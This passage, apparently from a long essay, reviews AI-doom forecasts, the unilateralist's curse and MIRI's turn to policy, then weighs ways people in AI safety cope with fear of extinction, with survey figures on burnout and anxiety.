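Commenters had raised a different problem at the time. The 2030 bet made sense only for someone who thought AI was more than 75% likely to meet at least two milestones, and the fire-alarm post had claimed only a 30% chance of dangerous AI. Barnett replied that the milestones fell far short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give them a much higher one. He wrote that he would be "genuinely baffled" if somebody thought AGI was imminent while cars still drove badly, robots couldn't wash dishes and AI struggled with math word problems. The post's author answered that a dangerous AI would mostly need to be superb at software engineering, and that driving and handling dishes were separate problems. The author's argument has held up better so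 far, since AI met the mathematics milestone before the deadline but has not met the ones for driving and dishwashing.

Ruby's other example, *What 2026 looks like*, was a year-by-year story that Daniel Kokotajlo posted in August 2021. He got the broad course right, with ever larger models, mounting hype and then useful assistants, but progress came faster than he expected. He predicted that AI would match expert players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and Meta announced a system that played at a strong human level in November 2022. He put the age of the AI assistant in 2026, and ChatGPT came out in the same month as Meta's system. By contrast, he expected propaganda and censorship to divide the internet much more sharply than they have.

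Both of Ruby's examples underestimated the pace of AI, one of them badly. This doesn't show that the bettors should have deferred to someone else. Because they had named milestones and a date, they found out within months that they were wrong, and they said so in public. A reader who had only absorbed or resisted the forum's mood would have had no prediction to check.

Losing the bet changed Barnett and Besiroglu's minds about speed but didn't make them pessimists. They and Ege Erdil later founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) responded to critics who say their work will destroy the world, and complained that no single text sets out the critics' case. One reader replied that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated the demand to count only empirical evidence. Extinction can't leave a track record, so some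 of the argument has to be theoretical. But a theory about very powerful AI should also have implications for the weaker systems that already exist, and it's fair to ask its supporters what those are.

Short timelines aren't a sign of good judgement either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast about as well as those who expected it later. Some people have long timelines because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, while others, like Erdil, expect fast progress but think benchmarks are weak evidence of how close AGI is.

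Ruby's claim that there was time to reflect was true of the weeks he was talking about. Nobody built AGI that spring, and a reader who waited until the end of June could compare Yudkowsky's and Christiano's full arguments. The claim is less comforting over a period of years, because if the layperson had started a three-year degree in the autumn of 2022, they would have finished in the summer that AI reached gold at the Olympiad.

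### The unilateralist's curse

Ruby took his last warning from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by the Oxford researchers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. They imagine a group of well-meaning people, any of whom can take some action alone. Each person estimates the action's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it too dangerous to publish the details, but a single scientist who disagrees can make them public.

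Suppose a plan is harmful, and each of ten people has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it as good. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that somebody goes ahead. With twenty people, the chance that somebody goes ahead rises to 88%. If the ten voted instead, and acted only when at least six were in favour, the chance would fall to about one in 6,800.

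That last figure depends on the errors being independent. Ruby's readers had all been through the same alarming fortnight on the same forum. If ten people always make the same mistake together, the chance that somebody acts is only 10%, but taking a vote doesn't reduce it. Ruby's advice to consult people who work on existential risk is therefore most useful when those people have different information from the person asking.

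The curse is worse when the group is a large audience. If 100,000 people read a frightening forecast and each has a one in 100,000 chance of doing something terrible because of it, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Garfinkel thought people should take this possibility seriously, even if whoever acted had no direct connection to those who work on AI risk. In November 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a man formerly associated with Stop AI, a protest group. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence.

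Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for instance by following a majority. They also describe the reverse problem, in which any member can block a good plan, so the most pessimistic member decides. They admit that their principle might not have served humanity well in the past, because mavericks made a good deal of progress that their contemporaries would have stopped.

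### Whether caution about politics cost time

Ruby's guess that others had already rejected the untried political plans is sound only if many people had considered them. Grace doubted that they had. In her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she argued that people who feared AI had put nearly all their effort into making it safe and had dismissed, without much thought, the idea of slowing it down, even though societies had held back other technologies, such as human cloning. She suspected that they tended to treat any force that isn't zero as overwhelming. People who think this way will consider a regulation worthless if it can't stop every dangerous project, even though a delay of a few years might be valuable.

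MIRI also turned to political work. Stewart (2024) reported in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* that the organisation's new top priority was "broad public communication and policy change". Its leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. MIRI was also starting a team to work on the technical side of regulation. The fire-alarm post's call for limits on computing power had been withdrawn two years earlier, and now one of the most prominent organisations in the field was asking for something more drastic.

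That doesn't mean the campaign should have gone ahead. MIRI's hope came largely from the change in public discussion after ChatGPT, which didn't exist when Ruby wrote. A clumsy campaign in the spring of 2022 might have attracted little interest and made it harder to win people over later. But too few people spent the eight months between Ruby's post and Grace's essay working out what a good campaign would look like. Ruby warned against acting alone and said that conversations about bold plans could start at once, but a frightened reader could easily have taken this as a reason to stay out of politics. Ruby repeated the warning in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*.

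## Whether to accept the fear or try to end it

In 2022 Ruby told frightened readers to be gentle with themselves and find their own way to live with a high P(doom). In April 2025 he described his in a much longer post, *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*. He had become a father the year before, and he writes that he doesn't know whether his daughter will live to be a teenager.

He compares his situation to having a loved one with a terminal illness. The patient has a small but uncertain number of years left, no known treatment works, and survival would be quite surprising. Perhaps he could find an experimental cure, or even invent one with heroic effort. But he has the illness too, and so does everyone he has ever loved. He feels he is losing more than a normal lifespan. Until recently he thought science might defeat ageing and let people live for millennia, and a speech at his wedding in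 2015 described a future "when the lovers never need to die".

Ruby puts the chance that things still go well at perhaps 3% or 5%, and says he isn't sure. His pessimism is mostly about people. He thinks alignment may be solvable, but not by people who aren't trying especially hard, and that most decision-makers don't take the danger seriously enough. He expects regulation to fail because companies that never cared about its purpose will get around it.

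He also distrusts his own pessimism. Uncertainty is hard to bear, so he feels a pull towards raising his estimate of doom until he can be sure, and bad news hurts less if he has no hope left. Depression also makes people more pessimistic about everything, including AI. This warning is useful because people on LessWrong who worry about wishful thinking usually picture someone who wants to believe they are safe.

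### How Ruby lives with it

Ruby's basic rule is to get as much value out of life as he can, which he thinks people should do anyway. He divides this into "harvesting" good things now and "sowing" for the future. Most of the possible value lies in the future, but he gives three reasons to harvest some of it early: people work better when they enjoy their lives, the future may not arrive, and someone who never has anything good may forget what the work is for. He asks whether you would burn your last thousand dollars if a fire had already destroyed the other $999,000 of your million. So he still has good meals, listens to music and plays with his child, and he keeps working in case humanity gets luckier than it deserves.

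Ruby allows two legitimate ways to change an unpleasant feeling, which are to make your beliefs truer and to change the world. Ruby considers it illegitimate to talk yourself into something false, or to distract yourself in a way that makes you worse at dealing with the cause. A frightened person can legitimately feel better by finding a good argument that the risk is lower or by helping to lower it, but not by drinking or playing addictive video games to avoid thinking about it. Keeping a gratitude journal is fine because it draws attention to good things without hiding the bad ones.

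When neither legitimate way is available, Ruby recommends Acceptance, which he contrasts with Struggling. He accepts that he feels terrible about the world ending, and that he can go on feeling terrible without doing everything possible to make the feeling stop. He doesn't accept that the world will end, and he wants to prevent it. A tattoo on his left wrist reads "The storm rages within, yet I hold space for it". He finds that when he stops fighting the fear, it is more likely to fade into the background for a while, and that he can be sad and enjoy his dinner at the same time.

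Ruby took this from a family of treatments that includes acceptance and commitment therapy and dialectical behaviour therapy, but he says he never found a source that explains it the way he uses it. Trials of those therapies would therefore be only indirect evidence of whether his version works.

He also refuses to look away, and calls himself a "Looker". He reasons that people should spend some of their time staring at doom but not all of it, that nearly everyone spends far too little, and that he may as well err toward too much. He admits this may hurt him a bit. This argument is the least convincing part of the guide, because one person's extra attention doesn't make up for other people's neglect unless it leads to action.

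It also fits badly with his own rule that distraction is wrong only if it makes a person worse at dealing with the problem. An alignment researcher who never thought about extinction might well choose worse projects, but a retired teacher who stopped reading about AI would lose very little.

Ruby answers this in his comments on C. S. Lewis's essay about the atomic bomb, which someone read aloud at a gathering of the Bay Area community in December 2022. In the passage that Scammell and DivineMango quote, Lewis hopes that if the bomb comes, people will be "doing sensible and human things" such as teaching, bathing the children and playing tennis. Ruby likes some of it but thinks Lewis treats the bomb as something nobody can influence. He says even ordinary people in a democracy can lobby their government about AI, so they should spend quite a lot of their moments thinking about it. But lobbying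 takes little time. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that people outside the field set a reminder to call their representatives every month or two, delete Twitter, and otherwise not think about AI too much. That would meet most of Ruby's objection while requiring them to spend far less time thinking about AI.

### Other ways of being okay

Valentine, a LessWrong writer, wants people to stop panicking before they do anything else. According to Scammell and DivineMango's summary of "Here's the exit", he claims that most discussion of alignment on the forum is an addictive way of burying bodily and emotional pain under intense thought. He doesn't deny that AI is dangerous. But he writes that if your body is preparing for an emergency and your survival doesn't depend on what you do in the next few minutes, "you are not perceiving reality accurately".

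Panic is poor preparation for years of work. Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, made a similar point on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026. He said that constant vigilance readies the body for drastic action and is unhealthy to keep up. But Valentine goes too far in calling panic a misperception. Someone who has just received a terminal diagnosis may panic even though they know they won't die that afternoon. Panicking doesn't help them, but it doesn't mean they have any fact wrong.

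Ruby disliked the theatrical style of Valentine's essay and wasn't sure that people must overcome their fear before they can be useful. But he thought the advice was good and closer than most to a practical guide, and he suggested reading it "with a few grains of salt". Another reader objected that Valentine presents only a choice between being drunk and being sober, when people can do important work while gradually coming to terms with their emotions.

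Another option is to set a date for checking whether the alarm was justified. *Consider chilling out in 2028* compares talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. Its author guesses that in 2028 people will be saying that AGI is taking slightly longer than expected but is just around the corner. Ruby would have little reason to object to such a check, since anyone who calmed down because of it would be responding to evidence. But an uneventful 2028 would be evidence mainly about when AGI will arrive, and much less about whether it will be safe.

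In "A Way to Be Okay", Duncan Sabien advises basing your view of yourself on whether you did the best you could with what you had. He says everyone's death would still be a tragedy, but it "can't quite cut at the core of you". Gretta Duleba's companion essay, "Another Way to Be Okay", mixes approaches based on presence and acceptance. Ruby really likes Sabien's essay and recommends Duleba's, especially on grieving, though he thinks she covers his own themes in less depth.

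One commenter thought a version of Sabien's approach looked self-deceptive. Ruby guessed that the commenter was worried about redefining victory because you can't win. He didn't think Sabien was necessarily doing that, and he insisted that doom may change a person's strategy but not their values. Sabien's idea meets that standard as long as he still minds losing, which he plainly does.

Johannes Mayer goes further, reporting that he was able to contemplate certain doom, with all the reasons for it in mind, and feel at peace while still intending to work against it. He points out that people happily play survival games in which the enemy always overwhelms them in the end. He thinks that reaching this state requires you to stop wanting the doominess to go away and stop reaching for slim hopes. He suspects he learned how from meditation, and what he calls his lazy recommendation is to try meditating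 or "just give up the struggle". He adds that his experience may be a fluke and that he might feel different soon.

Ruby found this similar to his own approach in some ways and foreign in others, and wasn't sure he understood how to do it. He noticed that if you accept a feeling in order to get rid of it, you are still fighting it. His own method has this problem too, although he says accepting a feeling for that reason sometimes works anyway. He also wasn't sure he wanted peace. He thinks it's appropriate to feel bad when the world is in a bad way, and he mostly wants relief to come from the world improving. One of Mayer's readers, a parent, went further and argued that fury at the people imposing the risk is also healthy, and more likely than calm to turn the public against dangerous technology.

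Yudkowsky later gave his own answer in an essay where he presented his methods of staying sane as unteachable. He wrote it because a colleague thought he should, and he warned readers twice that it probably wouldn't help them. One of his points was that people make the end of the world into a drama about themselves. A researcher replied that their anxiety had nothing to do with drama. They used to read Toby Ord's book on existential risk before bed and slept badly, but didn't connect the two until their girlfriend did. They stopped reading it and slept fine. They told someone who asked that they hadn't gone on to read it during the day instead.

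### Whether looking can become a compulsion

Under *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a commenter wrote that Ruby's approach sounded like obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). In OCD, a person performs a ritual, which may be purely mental, to relieve the distress caused by a thought. The relief doesn't last, so they have to repeat the ritual. The commenter thought Ruby was repeatedly going over his reasons for expecting doom, hoping that one more insight would change how he felt. Because so many people seem not to care, someone like this may also feel a duty to believe in doom for as many hours a day as possible.

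Ruby partly anticipated this. He writes that feelings of doom seem "ripe" for an anxious or OCD-like fixation, and that someone who can think of nothing else probably has a mental health problem as well as a justified fear. He recommends that such people try exposure and response prevention, in which a patient faces whatever triggers the distress and resists the compulsive ritual. The commenter also recommends it, calling it the "gold standard" for OCD.

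Ruby and the commenter disagree about what the patient should face. Ruby wants people to face their painful feelings and whatever provokes them. The commenter suggests that Ruby spend one to five minutes in private making the best case that "p(doom) is close to 0, I was mistaken". If thinking about doom is what hurts, Ruby has chosen the right exposure. But if thinking about doom has become the ritual, more of it will make things worse, and the frightening thing to face is the possibility of not worrying. Readers could get some idea of which applies to them by noticing whether they feel worse when reminded of AI or when they realise they haven't thought about it all day.

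Greenberg's account of anxiety partly supports the commenter. He told 80,000 Hours about a friend who flies regularly and is still terrified of it. The friend checks the weather constantly and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he never learns that flying is safe, only that it's safe for someone who checks. Greenberg thinks that people who follow every piece of AI news are often doing something similar, and that nearly all the articles they read just remind them of a danger they already knew about. He recommends choosing a few trusted sources and ignoring the rest.

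The comparison is imperfect because flying is safe, while Ruby thinks AI isn't. But checking the news doesn't make AI safer, so Ruby could give up that habit without changing his mind about the danger. Nobody can diagnose a stranger from a blog post, and Ruby says he doesn't try to keep doom in mind at every moment. The commenter copes by keeping a list of things they care about, with their job first, family second and doom third, and not letting doom move up.

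### How many people are struggling, and why

A reader under Yudkowsky's 2022 post asked for guidance on mental health and guessed that thinking about doom hurt 10–40% of AI researchers "pretty badly", while admitting to not knowing much about them. A climate activist replied that their own movement had faced the same problem, with people so depressed, some suicidally, that it was becoming a main threat to the campaign. The activists set up training and whole teams to deal with it, and asked members what work they found rewarding and could keep up for another decade. The activist said burnout had fallen and people had not needed optimism to keep going, but gave no figures.

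Greenberg and Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts the podcast, later gathered some data. His team surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes, and between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45. Very few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression, but the typical respondent ticked six psychological problems from a list, and 52% said these problems harmed their effectiveness at least moderately.

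| Reported by respondents | Share |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death, their own or others' | 22% |

Rodriguez (2026) reports about 80 respondents overall. Even with a random sample of that size, a figure such as 54% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The sample wasn't random, and the bias could run in either direction, because people with problems may be keener to answer such a survey and people who have already quit are less likely to see it. The results also combine answers from people who fear extinction and people who work on factory farming.

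The fear that Ruby writes about is near the bottom of the table. Difficulty switching off, feeling like an impostor and guilt are common in any demanding job, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the survey with studies of young academics. In an international survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of their mental health. The questions differ, but AI safety doesn't look exceptional. Someone replied that academia has notoriously low pay and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety has plenty of money, so similar levels of distress must have another cause. The first commenter answered that much of the field relies on short fellowships. By one estimate, AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time jobs in 2025, which is probably an undercount, and people who run training programmes expected to offer at least 2,000 research fellowships in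 2026. For people who have to apply for a new position every few months, a permanent job may help more than learning to accept their fear about AI.

*Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, an advice post from December 2025, reports by contrast that burnout in the field usually comes from a lack of hope, which is why people who take a few months off often return with the same problem. Greenberg's figures make this doubtful as a general rule. In them, 59% of respondents reported burnout and only 29% reported hopelessness or depression, so at least half of those with burnout didn't report feeling hopeless.

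The post's remedies would also make Ruby uneasy. It suggests spending a few minutes a day imagining that your plan works, and finding more hopeful company. The imagining is much like keeping a gratitude journal, as long as nobody becomes more confident of success because of it. Seeking hopeful company is riskier, because the post recommends it on the grounds that people pick up beliefs from those around them. By Ruby's standards, choosing friends to become more hopeful is self-deception. But pessimistic friends influence beliefs in the same way, so people whose friends all expect to die should also be wary of how likely they think doom is.

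Therapists see the people who are struggling most. Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist with clients in AI safety, described six patterns in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* (2023), each illustrated by a character. Alex leaves a company that works on ageing because he expects AI either to kill everyone or to solve ageing. He also wonders whether to bother flossing. Bella's therapist treats her fear as irrational, which makes her more anxious. When a reader from outside the field said they had all six problems, Ivanov agreed that the problems aren't unique to AI safety. But he said he sees them far more often in clients from that field than in others.

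Bella's case matches Greenberg's point that therapists often ask anxious patients to weigh the evidence for a worry, which doesn't help someone who has already weighed it and concluded that the danger is real. One of Ruby's readers had tried talking to friends and parents, and thought about seeing a therapist for the first time, but didn't want to give the therapist something new to fear.

### What seems to help

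Greenberg's definition of acceptance is close to Ruby's. He told 80,000 Hours about a patient who will probably die within a year but can still improve their chances. The patient does best to stop mentally rebelling against the likely outcome and keep doing whatever might help, since denial could lead them to neglect treatment. Greenberg adds that people suffer less once they adjust what they treat as normal. For example, someone with $7,000 in the bank is miserable if they have just lost $3,000 and delighted if they have just gained it.

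This would be hard for Ruby, whose idea of normal included living for thousands of years. He criticises Lewis for saying that everyone was going to die anyway, because he thinks each lost year is worth being upset about. He can believe that and still stop comparing every day with the long life he once hoped for.

Some respondents to Greenberg's survey said that their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem, and a couple complained that they couldn't report in the survey that the work had improved their mental health. Greenberg finds this unsurprising, since one of the most effective treatments for depression is to have people start doing things they used to value, even if they expect to get nothing out of them. It also fits Ruby's view that trying to change the world is one of two legitimate ways to feel better. But these respondents are the ones who found the work bearable enough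 to continue.

None of these accounts compares people who accepted their fear with similar people who distracted themselves or argued themselves out of it. The only figure for a treatment comes from Rethink Wellbeing, which runs peer-led groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Its operations lead says results from earlier groups, made up of ambitious altruists in general, suggest that participants might gain four to eight productive hours a week. The organisation was recruiting for its next groups at the time and gave no comparison with people who hadn't taken part.
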